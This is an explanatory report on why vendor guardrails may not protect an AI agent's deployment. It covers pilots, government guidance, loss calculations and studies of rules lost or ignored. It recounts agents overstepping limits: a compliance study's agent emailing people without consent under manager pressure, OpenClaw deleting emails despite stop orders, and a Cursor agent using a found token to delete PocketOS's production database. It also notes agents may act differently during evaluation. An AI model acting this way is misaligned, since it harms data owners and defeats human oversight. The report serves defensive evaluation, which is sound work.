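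The retailer runs 500 invented orders through the agent on a copy of the database, with an employee approving each change, and nothing goes wrong. If one task in 1,000 leads to a harmful error, and the tasks are independent, a pilot of 500 has about a 61% chance of showing no errors (0.999^500 ≈ 0.61). The retailer would need about 3,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

The invented orders are also harmless, which a larger sample wouldn't fix. None of them has instructions hidden in the delivery notes, a half-finished refund or an address that three systems store differently. The employee may also have corrected mistakes that the agent would later make alone. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI readiness checklist for sponsors, managers and practitioners* includes the question of whether the test environment is "controlled, representative". These qualities conflict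 because the easiest way to control a test is to remove whatever makes the live system dangerous.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that AI agents may behave differently during evaluation. They add that current tests can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reproduce real conditions, which makes reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". These limits apply to buyers' tests as well as vendors', which is a reason to treat a clean result from either as weak evidence. The tests are still worth running because a failure would be informative. The agencies recommend trying agents in an isolated environment and regularly checking whether they can get past guardrails, monitors and human approval.

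Under the Digital Transformation Agency's rules, agencies must not go beyond early design or experimental stages until they have confirmed that their data quality, governance and security suit the agent's level of autonomy. By that standard, the retailer's pilot is evidence only about an agent whose work an employee approves. To test write access, the retailer would have to let the agent write without approval on a realistic copy of the production system, using the same credential it will have there. Sure suggests that such tests include stale data, conflicting policies, missing approvals and attempts to misuse tools.

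### Production approval

The senior manager who approves production access reads in a summary that the vendor completed the questionnaire, the certificate is valid, the remaining risk is low and the pilot ran without problems. These statements are accurate, but the low risk rating depends on a guardrail that nobody tested against the live database. Because the vendor said that its product blocks destructive actions, the manager reasonably concludes that the agent can't destroy the retailer's order data.

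Digital NSW recommends several checks at this point that would expose the gap. It advises agencies to update the risk assessment, because production may bring new data and a wider scope. They should activate the guardrails, audit which tools and systems the agent can use, and test manual takeover and rollback in an environment like production. They should also register the agent and, by default, limit each owner to three to five agents, so that the owner has time to oversee them.

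The manager can also approve an agent with limits or conditions. In Sure's framework, an evaluation can end in approval, restriction, repairs before deployment, rejection or continued monitoring. Sure gives the example of a finance agent that may prepare a $75,000 payment, but the payment instruction isn't sent until the required approval exists. For the retailer, restriction could mean issuing only the narrow database account for unshipped orders. The approval would then name the operations and the credential, so a later reader could see what the manager had agreed to.

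### Connections added after approval

A month later, the orders team connects the approved agent to the refund system and the shared mailbox. Each connection takes a few minutes and costs nothing, so it triggers no procurement review. The product is the one security staff approved, but it can now read messages from strangers and pay out money.

Both Australian governments try to prevent this. Digital NSW advises agencies to limit integrations and to review and re-approve any changes to them. The Digital Transformation Agency recommends giving agents only the tools they need, with clear permissions and execution limits, and maintaining approvals for high-impact tools. It says agencies "should" do these things, but "must" identify guardrails and access limits. An agency could therefore meet the "must" requirement on the day of approval and later lose track of what the agent can access.

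### The case for relying on the vendor

Buyers have good reason to accept a vendor's word on many of these points. The vendor knows how its product works and which failures it has already fixed. It sees attacks and mistakes across many customers, while a single buyer may see none until its first serious loss. Testing can also cost more than a small company can spend. A retailer with three IT staff couldn't repeat Anthropic's large experiment with paid testers. Small buyers would probably learn more from one good test by the vendor than from many poor tests of their own.

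Government rules allow this division of labour. Dundas Lawyers' *Artificial intelligence law*, a law firm's summary of Australia's AI standard, says that some of the standard's requirements apply conditionally, and that an organisation may need either an agreement with the outside provider or rigorous testing and monitoring to meet them. When an organisation uses a model without adapting it or connecting it to the organisation's own material, the provider carries out parts of the standard.

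The argument is strongest for facts about the product, such as how often a filter catches a known attack. The vendor is much less able to judge the deployment. It doesn't know that the retailer's database account can also change prices, or that a warehouse program copies every address change within seconds. The retailer can find out both without specialist testers. It can also read the permissions on the credential, narrow them and try a few forbidden changes, which might take an afternoon. A small buyer that can't do this could limit the agent to drafting changes for staff.

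### What the Five Eyes agencies advise

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance published much more cautious guidance. They tell organisations to limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to grant an agent "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They make no exception for products with good guardrails. They recommend guardrails as one of several overlapping layers of protection and warn against relying on any single mechanism.

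The rule against broad access would stop the retailer from issuing a credential for the whole database but would allow the narrow account for unshipped orders. The restriction to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks is harder to apply, because a wrong size is easy to correct but a customer's address is personal data. The agencies advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, so the retailer has to decide which tasks qualify.

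A one-off approval can go out of date as other systems come to depend on the agent. In the agencies' procurement example, the organisation had evaluated the agent's permissions only at initial deployment, and other agents had since come to rely on its output and trust its actions. Even a careful first review would have missed this dependence because it didn't exist yet.

A second hypothetical case, closer to the retailer, concerns third parties. An organisation's agent sorts customer-support tickets and looks up accounts. The organisation adds an outside scheduling component without thoroughly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at startup. An attacker takes over the component. Because the agent keeps relying on old authorisation decisions, the attacker can use account functions that should need a fresh check, and then reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.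 The weakness came from the outside component, regardless of what the support agent's vendor had said about its guardrails.

The agencies therefore advise buyers to verify where outside components come from, to let agents use only approved versions of approved tools, and to check those tools regularly. When buying an agent, organisations should consult official guidance on the software bill of materials, a list of the components inside a product. A tool may change after it is approved, since some tools load new packages while running. The agencies also note that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, so they recommend standard descriptions without sales language.

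Few published sources object that the guidance is too restrictive. The closest to an objection is a mild suggestion in Mondaq's legal update, *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, that organisations consider the recommendations alongside other business priorities, the pace of innovation and their own tolerance for risk. Some press coverage made the advice sound stricter than it is. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* summarised it as using agents only "where strictly necessary", whereas the agencies ask organisations to consider alternatives, including dropping tasks of little value. In June, *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI* (Berger, 2026) reported that the alliance was encouraging companies to use AI. A company can follow both recommendations by using AI widely while restricting what its agents can change.

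A stronger objection is that restricting agents to low-risk tasks would rule out many of the uses that companies most want, even where an agent made fewer mistakes than the staff it replaced. The guidance itself is not fully consistent with the restriction, since it includes advice on human approval for high-stakes actions and temporary credentials for high-impact ones, which an organisation would hardly need if its agents did only low-risk work. The agencies answer that organisations should put reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency until security practices and evaluation methods mature. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), a web edition last modified in September, keeps both recommendations.

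### Comparing losses before and after

Instead of following a general rule, a buyer can estimate whether a guardrail offsets the risk of the access it is meant to justify. The figures in this example are invented.

The retailer's agent handles 10,000 tasks a year and makes one harmful error per 1,000, or ten a year. When staff enter the changes, an error costs $200 on average, mostly for returned goods, so the expected loss is $2,000 a year. When the agent can write to the whole database, an error costs $50,000 on average, because some errors damage thousands of orders before anyone notices. The vendor's guardrail stops 95% of the errors it is in a position to catch.

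If the guardrail covers every route by which the agent could do harm, an average of half an error a year gets through, and the expected loss is $25,000. That is more than twelve times the original loss, even though the guardrail works as advertised. If it checks deletions but not overwrites, and each accounts for half the errors, it stops 95% of five errors and none of the other five. An average of 5.25 errors a year then get through, and the expected loss is $262,500.

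The general condition takes four quantities. Let *c* be coverage, here the share of harmful errors that arise on routes the guardrail covers, and *e* its effectiveness, the share of errors it stops on those routes. Let *L0* be the average loss per error before the new access and *L1* the average loss afterwards. The guardrail stops a share *c·e* of all errors, so a share 1 − *c·e* gets through. If the agent makes *n* errors a year, the expected loss is *n·L0* before and *n*·(1 − *c·e*)·*L1* afterwards. The new access adds nothing to the expected loss if

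*n*·(1 − *c·e*)·*L1* ≤ *n·L0*.

Dividing both sides by *n·L1* gives the break-even condition:

1 − *c·e* ≤ *L0*/*L1*.

For the retailer, *L0*/*L1* is 200/50,000, or 0.004, so the guardrail would have to stop at least 99.6% of all harmful errors. A guardrail that covers only half the routes would stop only 50%, even if it caught every error on those routes.

The retailer can also reduce *L1*, which may be much easier than finding a guardrail that good. If the narrow account for unshipped orders keeps the average loss to $1,000, the guardrail has to stop only 80% of errors to break even.

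| Arrangement | Errors getting through each year | Average loss per error | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff enter the changes | 10 | $200 | $2,000 |
| Whole database, every route covered | 0.5 | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| Whole database, half the errors covered | 5.25 | $50,000 | $262,500 |
| Narrow account, every route covered | 0.5 | $1,000 | $500 |
| Narrow account, half the errors covered | 5.25 | $1,000 | $5,250 |

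A larger expected loss may still be worth accepting. If write access saves three minutes per task, it saves 500 hours a year, or $15,000 at $30 an hour. The narrow account with half the errors covered adds $3,250 to the expected loss, which is less than the retailer saves. Access to the whole database adds $23,000 even with full coverage, so it would be worthwhile only if it saved more than that and the narrow account couldn't deliver the same savings.

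The condition assumes that the agent makes the same number of harmful errors before and after. This favors the vendor because staff who enter the changes by hand probably catch some mistakes. If harmful errors doubled without those staff, the guardrail for the whole database would have to stop 99.8% of them. The calculation also uses averages, which are a poor guide for a company that couldn't survive a single very large loss. It also treats coverage as fixed, which may be reasonable for accidents but not for attacks, since an attacker who finds an uncovered route will keep using it.

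## Why a safeguard can fail to cover a deployment

The retailer had to assume a figure for coverage to work out whether a guardrail offset the risk of write access. No vendor can supply that figure, because coverage depends on the deployer's credential, settings, data and other tools as well as on the guardrail. The deployer therefore has to look for the gaps itself, preferably on a test copy and before granting access.

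### What the agent can reach and complete

OpenAI's enterprise guide offers three measures for comparing deployments. The reachable surface is everything an agent can read or do and everywhere it can send information. The effective blast radius is the damage that could still happen with the controls in place. The maximum completed effect is the most serious action the agent can finish before someone or something else has to approve the next step. The table applies these measures to the retailer's three options.

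| Arrangement | Reachable surface | Effective blast radius | Maximum completed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent drafts, staff enter changes | Reads all orders and addresses, writes drafts | Bad drafts that staff accept, leaks of customer data | A misleading draft |
| Narrow account | The same, plus edits to unshipped orders | Goods sent to the wrong place, leaks of customer data | A wrong address on every unshipped order |
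| Whole database | Reads, changes and deletes every record | Whatever the retailer can't restore from backups | Deletion of the entire order history |

Even with the narrow account, an agent that misread one instruction could redirect every waiting parcel before anyone looked. If the database allowed only 20 changes an hour and then required an employee's consent, the agent could redirect at most 20 orders before someone had to approve more. Drafting messages has risks too. OpenAI points out that requiring approval before a message goes out doesn't undo the agent's reading of sensitive records or stop a leak through another permitted path.

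The vendor's guardrail can limit how much damage the agent could do, but only to the extent that it works in this deployment. Until the retailer has tested it, it is prudent to assume that the guardrail doesn't limit the damage at all.

### The safeguard is only an instruction

An agent instructed to "never delete an order" will usually refuse to delete one, which looks the same to an observer as a database that rejects deletions. A retailer can check whether anything besides the instruction prevents deletions by removing it on a test copy of the system and asking the agent to delete an order. If the order is deleted, the instruction was the only safeguard.

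Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, measured how much protection a written rule gives. He created a fictional Hong Kong asset management firm with 38 staff and 415 synthetic contact records, and gave an agent simulated tools for searching contacts, looking up portfolios, reading documents and sending email. The agent's task was to send clients quarterly performance updates. Recipients had to be current clients, be classified as professional investors and have consented to marketing. In the main dataset, only 14 people met all three conditions. Marketing to people without their consent is a crime in Hong Kong, punishable by up to three years in prison.

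Voroshilov ran the same model 15 times with each of two versions of the agent's instructions. One version stated the conditions in a single sentence. The other said only that the agent "helps the team with client communications and quarterly reporting". Whenever the agent reported that it had finished, a simulated manager complained that it had reached too few people. There were six such messages. In the most forceful, the manager demanded "a serious number by end of day", but in none of them did the manager give permission to ignore a condition.

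The agent emailed ineligible people in 4 of the 15 runs where the conditions were written down and in 13 of the 15 where they were not. If the wording made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about once in 400 such experiments. In the worst run, it emailed all 14 eligible people and 206 ineligible ones.

The paper's abstract instead compares 13 of 15 with 2 of 15, but the full results show that the 2 of 15 comes from a milder condition in which the manager sent three messages. Of the 220 people contacted, 131, or about 60%, lacked consent. The abstract says 94% had no demonstrable consent, but that figure is the share who were ineligible for any reason.

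In all 15 runs with the conditions written down, the agent made at least one search that left out a condition, and these searches returned up to 213 ineligible people. The agent usually stopped without emailing them, so counting only the emails sent makes the written rule look more effective than it was. A deployer testing an agent should therefore record what the agent looks up and attempts, as well as what it completes.

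Which condition the agent dropped also depended on the firm's records. In the main dataset, it dropped the investor classification, which raised the number of candidates from 14 to 94. In a second dataset, where dropping the classification would have given only 19 candidates, it dropped consent in all 15 runs and got 140. Dropping consent would have yielded 140 in the main dataset as well, so the results don't quite fit Voroshilov's conclusion that the agent drops whichever condition yields the most people. Still, the same agent with the same instructions could evidently break different rules at two firms, and a vendor that has never seen their records couldn't predict which.

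Voroshilov then added four controls to the version with vague instructions: a statement of purpose repeated at every turn, a search tool that blocked queries outside the three conditions, a log, and a check before each email. With all four, the agent contacted no ineligible people in 15 runs. With only the log and the check, it tried to email ineligible people 2 to 12 times per run, and the check blocked every attempt. Voroshilov claims that each control is sufficient alone, but he never tested the restricted search tool without the others, and writing the conditions into the instructions had already failed in four runs. The evidence is strongest for the check, which is an enforced safeguard.

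The study is a preprint by one author, who scored the runs himself and has a commercial interest in advising Hong Kong firms on AI governance. Nearly all the runs used one model, deepseek-chat. He repeated the vague version only twice on GPT-4o, which also searched too widely and in one run emailed at least 28 ineligible people. Neither model is current. He presents the result as proof that the failure can happen and makes no claim about how often it does. The rates would probably differ for another firm or a newer model, but the direction of the result quite plausibly would not.

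A vendor's test usually states the task precisely, because otherwise nobody could score it. A buyer can therefore learn little from the score about an agent whose deployer described the job in one vague sentence and didn't write down the real rules, which only a compliance officer knows.

### The rule drops out of the working context

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent started deleting messages and continued despite the orders to stop that she typed from her phone, until she ran to her computer. In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), she explained that the size of the real inbox had "triggered compaction", during which the agent lost her instruction. *The world's largest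 tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she called it a "rookie mistake". Her explanation may be incomplete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had already deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, and had not worked out whether she had missed one.

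A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session approaches that limit, the harness routinely replaces the earlier part with a summary, a process called compaction. A summary written to continue the task tends to preserve the goal and the progress, but it can easily leave out a standing rule such as "ask me first".

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment based on Yue's case. The agent had tools for listing, reading and deleting emails and the same instruction not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, when a scripted message told it to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The compaction summary omitted the rule in 75 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with deletions. When the researchers restated the rule after compaction, the agent still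 deleted emails in 13 sessions, so an agent sometimes breaks a rule even when the rule is in its context.

Their further tests suggest why a small trial can pass. On one dataset, about 90% of the rules survived in sessions of 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but fewer survived as sessions approached 100,000. Long sessions may also be compacted repeatedly. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), which tested agents on tasks lasting hours, found that on average about one of three rules was missing after the first compaction and two after the tenth.

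The rules a deployer adds for itself are the most at risk. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models nine rules and later asked them to break each one. None did while the rule was in view, but after compaction they broke it 30% of the time, with rates ranging from 0% to 59% depending on the model. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company rules, such as a $100 spending limit or a ban on emailing outsiders. They rose by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, presumably because training had already taught the models to refuse. A vendor that tests its product against widely shared norms could therefore report excellent results that don't apply to the retailer's own rule about shipped orders. Chen made the summaries very short, so an ordinary harness may lose fewer rules.

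The retailer can test for this gap by asking the agent to break a rule at the start of a session, and again after ordinary work has made the harness compact the session several times. It should also find out where the harness keeps the rule. In Chen's tests, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, a block of standing instructions that many harnesses don't summarize. A rule kept there survives compaction, but it is still an instruction that the agent can disobey.

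### The safeguard checks language while the harm lies in a valid command

Many guardrails began as filters for chat, where the harm is in the words. But an agent can do damage with a command that contains nothing offensive or suspicious. For example, "Set the delivery address of all open orders to the warehouse" produces a valid database command that overwrites the address on every open order.

A model that refuses a request in conversation may still carry it out when it has tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared chat and tool use with 2,304 prompts and found that a model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to the safety of its tool calls. In the worst case, the model made unsafe tool calls for 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. In four of the five models, the internal signal behind refusals was weaker when the model was choosing an action. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reached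 the same conclusion with a different set of six leading models in regulated fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals. Even with instructions that stressed safety, it found 219 cases in which the text was safe but the tool call was not. Rules applied by software at run time reduced information leaks in all six models but had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls.

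Human reviewers can make the same mistake as a language filter. The fault with the emails that Voroshilov's agent sent was in the list of recipients. Each email was well written and contained the correct figures, so a compliance officer reading them one by one would have approved them.

Deployers should test a safeguard with ordinary, polite requests that would produce harmful commands, and judge the result by checking the state of the database. The agent's reply is poor evidence because it may describe a refusal that didn't happen.

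### The safeguard watches one route while the agent has another

A guardrail that inspects every call to the retailer's order tool will catch a deletion made with that tool. But the agent may also be able to import spreadsheets that overwrite existing orders. Importing a blank spreadsheet would then have much the same effect as a deletion, and the guardrail would not inspect it. The vendor's claim would still be true of the order tool, which may be the only tool the vendor knew about.

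Tools that are harmless on their own can also become dangerous in combination. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that can both access sensitive data and send messages outside the company, and so could disclose the data. Another example is a command line with unrestricted internet access, which can bypass higher-level controls. OpenAI recommends that companies test combinations of tools as well as each tool separately.

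The retailer can list every tool, credential and connected service that could erase or overwrite an order, then try to do so through each one. If some attempts succeed, moving the limit into the database is usually better than adding a filter to every route, because all the routes end at the database, including any the retailer forgot to list.

### The credential permits more than the deployer believes

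Staff often describe a credential by its purpose. "The key for updating addresses" may have been created for that task, although the service that issued it lets the holder do anything. The agent will use the key only to update addresses until it meets a problem that wider powers would solve. OpenAI warns that a connection to a tool is not permission to use every capability the tool exposes, but the tool cannot check what the deployer meant to permit.

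This is the easiest gap to test because the test doesn't require the agent. An employee can use the agent's credential to connect to a copy of the system, then try to delete an order, change a price and read the customer table. The agent can do anything that succeeds in this test, even if it has been instructed not to.

The employee should also revoke the credential and check that access ends. OpenAI notes that stopping a task may not cancel a token already issued to another service, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. It recommends short-lived credentials that each cover one resource and action, which limit the damage if revocation fails.

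### The agent inherits its operator's permissions

When an agent runs under its user's account, its permissions change with the user. If a junior clerk who can't issue refunds runs the retailer's pilot, the agent can't issue them either. When a finance manager opens the same agent after the launch, it can pay out money. The product, guardrail and approval are the same, but the pilot never tested the agent with those permissions.

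The retailer should repeat its tests under the most powerful account that anyone will use with the agent, then check whether the records show both who started the task and which agent carried it out. OpenAI advises companies to give agents separate identities from their staff, so that an agent can have narrower rights than its user and investigators can tell on whose authority it acted.

### A safe default changes

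A setting that protected the deployment when it was approved may later change. An administrator may turn off a confirmation step that annoys staff, or the vendor may ship a new default, as the makers of both coding agents described earlier did. Connected tools also change. OpenAI describes a connector that starts as read-only but gains a write action in an update, and advises companies to keep new actions disabled until the tool's owner has reviewed them.

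When the retailer approves the deployment, it can save a copy of the settings and a list of every action available to the agent. After each update, it can compare the current state with the saved one and try the forbidden actions again. A short script could do this overnight. The retailer should also log in as an ordinary user and try to switch the protection off, because a default that users can change doesn't guarantee protection.

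### When the test itself protects the agent

All of these tests can be falsely reassuring if the test environment is faulty. Voroshilov discovered that his simulated contact search listed the most compliant records first and returned only 50, so the agent appeared well behaved because it couldn't reach ineligible people however widely it searched. No failed test revealed this sorting error. He found it by looking for ways the simulation might be keeping the agent from failing, and discarded 45 pilot runs as a result. A deployer can guard against this by first carrying out the forbidden action by hand in the test environment and confirming that the damage occurs and appears in the log.

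Tests on invented data can also miss failures. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) describe running a customer-screening agent at a Vietnamese bank in shadow mode, where it worked on cases but its decisions had no effect. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. They then used a simulated test to trace the problem to a name-conversion rule that dropped the accents from Vietnamese letters. The anecdote is brief and comes from researchers promoting their own testing method, but a vendor that tested only with English names could not have found this fault.

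### What enforced rules can cover

If the affected system enforces a limit, it doesn't matter whether the agent remembers the rule, which route it takes or how it phrases the command. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined the rules in three benchmarks: τ²-Bench (airline customer service), CAR-bench (an in-car voice assistant) and MedAgentBench (medical records). They judged that software could enforce 93 of the 126 rules (74%) in this way. For 95% of those, a simple measure was enough, such as checking that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it.

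The share of rules that software could enforce varied from 17 of 18 in the car benchmark to 34 of 57 in the medical records benchmark. A language model had written the medical rules because that benchmark had none. The rules that software couldn't enforce concerned the agent's tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. For example, one common-sense rule forbids offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Software could block compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", but it would then refuse a customer who wrote "I want my money back".

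The researchers then ran the agents with the rules only in their instructions, and again with software that enforced them. With instructions alone, GPT-4o broke at least one enforceable rule in 52% of 50 tasks on τ²-Bench. GPT-5, a stronger model, did so in 20%, although the researchers couldn't classify another 10% of its runs. Better models therefore help a great deal, and current ones may do better still, but breaking a rule in one task out of five is far too often for a company whose agent can issue refunds. When simulated users tried to make GPT-5 break the medical rules, it did so in 62% of tasks with the same tools. Enforcement reduced all these violation rates to zero by design, because the software rejects any call that breaks a rule.

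### Whether enforced limits make agents less useful

A buyer who accepts this may still worry that hard limits will make an agent get less done, which Hong and colleagues also measured.

| Benchmark | Model | Runs breaking a rule, instructions only | Tasks completed, instructions only | Tasks completed, rules enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-Bench | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
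| CAR-bench | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Agents completed more tasks in every row of the table when the rules were enforced. The gains on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench are statistically significant, but those on τ²-Bench could be due to chance. The researchers attribute the gains to agents correcting themselves after a rejected call, which returns an error message identifying the broken rule. The agent then tries something permitted. Without enforcement, it would have finished with the wrong result.

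These benchmarks somewhat favour enforcement because the correct solution to each task normally complies with the rules, whereas real companies make exceptions. A retailer that blocks all changes to shipped orders will also block sensible ones, such as an employee resending a parcel that the courier has returned. Writing the rules can also require specialist knowledge, and the researchers left out ten medical rules because they lacked the expertise to specify them.

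Voroshilov's results show that an agent struggles when it meets limits without knowing what it is supposed to do. With all four controls, it emailed exactly the 14 eligible people in 13 of 15 runs and usually took about 20 steps. When it had the log and the check before sending but only vague instructions, it took 38 to 51 steps, and in two runs it reached nobody. The enforced check prevented the harm, but the written purpose let the agent finish the job, so a deployer has good reason to use both.

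OpenAI warns that limits that obstruct legitimate work can also drive staff to unsupervised tools. It recommends telling operators which limit blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception. For the returned parcel, the exception could be permission to edit one order until the employee has sent it.

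## Incidents involving production credentials

In three public cases between July 2025 and April 2026, a coding agent deleted live data or infrastructure. They happened on the coding platform Replit, inside Amazon, and at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The questions for each case are what safeguard the vendor had advertised, whether the deployer relied on it beforehand, how the deletion happened despite it, and what changed afterwards.

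### The PocketOS deletion

Cursor's coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page. PocketOS kept the database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) relays the founder Jer Crane's account from the next day. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the company's systems kept for testing, when it met an obstacle. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of storage, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. The volume held the production database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

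A mismatched credential blocked the agent, according to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*. To delete the volume, the agent needed a working one, and Crane says it found a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent sent one request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. The request contained the token, the name of the delete operation and the volume's identifier. Railway's software found the token valid and deleted the volume, as it would have for a customer's own deployment script.

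Within a day of the deletion, on Saturday morning, rental businesses that used PocketOS had people arriving to collect cars but no record of their bookings. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

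### A token with more power than its owner knew

PocketOS did not knowingly give the agent the power to delete its database. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which survives as a repost, Crane says the company created the token only to add and remove custom web domains, and would never have stored it had it known what else the token allowed. Crane has an obvious interest in saying so, but Railway largely supports his account. Abdelwahab writes that the token had account-wide access, the broadest kind Railway offers, and that the steps for creating one didn't make the choice of scope obvious. This admission is more credible because it is awkward for a hosting company to make.

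Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane says that Railway had none and that every token was in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab says that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. Those limits restrict where a token works. Abdelwahab also mentions limits on what a token's holder may do, but only for outside apps that a user authorises. A token confined to the production environment might therefore still have been able to delete the production volume, even if PocketOS had needed it only for domains. A narrower token would have reduced the damage an agent could do across the account, but it's not clear that it would have saved this database.

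PocketOS itself kept a working key in a file that a coding agent could read, and its only recent backups were in the same volume as the data. Crane calls this backup arrangement misleading, but he also quotes the line in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and much of the press coverage quoted its answer that it had guessed and had violated every principle it was given. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* rightly advises caution about details that come from the chatbot. A language model asked to explain an earlier action produces a plausible explanation from the text in its context, including the user's angry question, and may have no reliable access to whatever caused the action. Others could check the command, the token and the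 missing volume, but not the agent's statement that it assumed the deletion would affect only staging.

The agent's answer also appears to quote a rule from its instructions, which forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requests them. Git is a program for managing versions of code, so the rule, read literally, doesn't cover a deletion through a hosting company's API. Crane says the rules the agent cited match Cursor's documented instructions and his own project's rules. If PocketOS had no rule that covered deletions of any kind, its instructions had a gap even before the agent failed to follow them.

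### What Cursor had advertised

Crane accuses Cursor of marketing safety that its product didn't deliver. He says that Cursor's documentation describes "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands capable of damaging production systems, and that a company blog post emphasises human approval for privileged operations. He also says that Cursor markets Plan Mode as keeping the agent read-only until the user approves.

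The phrase "Destructive Guardrails" doesn't appear in the May or September 2026 version of Cursor's main security page, or in *Hooks for security and platform teams* (Feldstein, Scherr and McPeak), a Cursor post about safety checks supplied by partner companies. Cursor does offer hooks, small programs that run before or after an agent's action and can block it. Cursor's *Hooks* suggests using them to control risky operations such as writing to a database. Cursor's *Plan Mode* describes a mode in which the agent researches the code, asks questions and drafts a plan before it writes anything. The table compares Crane's descriptions with Cursor's wording in May 2026, about two weeks after the deletion.

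| Safeguard as Crane describes it | Cursor's own wording | What the customer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| "Destructive Guardrails" stop commands that could damage production | Hooks can "observe, block, or modify behavior" | Write or install a suitable hook |
| A person approves privileged operations | "Terminal commands need your approval by default" | Keep the default and read each command |
| Plan Mode keeps the agent read-only until approval | The agent "generates a reviewable plan you can edit before building" | Use Plan Mode for the task |

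A hook could probably have stopped this deletion. The agent contacted Railway with curl, a common program for sending web requests, and one of Cursor's examples is a hook that checks every command containing "curl". But the customer has to supply the script that decides what to refuse, and by default the action goes ahead if the hook crashes or times out. Crane doesn't say whether PocketOS had set up a hook.

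In October 2025, six months before the deletion, Cursor called its guardrails, including manual approval of sensitive actions by default, its "primary protection". By May 2026, it was telling users to review every terminal command before letting the agent run it. The request to Railway was a terminal command, so under that default a person should have seen it first. Someone at PocketOS may have approved it without understanding it, the company may have switched on automatic approval, or the approval step may have failed. Only the last would mean that Cursor's advertised control had malfunctioned, and it is unclear from Crane's account which of these happened.

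Plan Mode seems less relevant, since Crane never says that the agent was in it. Cursor also promoted the feature partly as a way to improve code quality. Smith's announcement post, *Plan Mode*, says that planning had "significantly" improved the agent's code. Crane does cite a December 2025 case in which a Cursor employee reportedly acknowledged a critical bug in how Plan Mode enforced its constraints, after an agent deleted files despite being told to run nothing. If Crane's account is accurate, users had public grounds to doubt that safeguard four months before the PocketOS deletion.

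Cursor's current documentation calls written rules like PocketOS's "suggestions, not guarantees" and says that there is no security boundary between an agent and its user's account. For companies that want stronger isolation, it recommends a dedicated machine with limited access to production. On such a machine, the agent might never have found the token.

There is no good evidence that PocketOS relied on Cursor's claims when it gave the agent access. Crane quotes them only after the incident, to show that the product fell short. He says that PocketOS used a leading model with explicit safety rules, as vendors tell developers to do, which suggests general confidence in the product. That confidence may have influenced the decision to run the agent on a computer that held company credentials. But it cannot have led PocketOS to grant deletion rights in production, because the company didn't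 know it was granting them.

### Railway's undo window

Railway had its own safeguard, but it did not apply to the agent's request. When a customer deleted a volume on Railway's website, the company waited 48 hours before erasing it, and the customer could cancel during that time. The agent used the API, where deletions took effect immediately.

On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer used the same API operation to resolve a conflict between two volumes and deleted the one with the production data (antjanlaban, 2026). In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, the customer describes this as a personal mistake and mentions no AI agent. A Railway employee replied that the recovery window applied only to the website and that the API "bypasses this safeguard", and quoted Railway's API documentation, which warned that the operation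 was permanent. A careful reader of the documentation could have learned of the difference, but someone who knew only that Railway let customers undo deletions would have expected to be able to undo those made through the API too.

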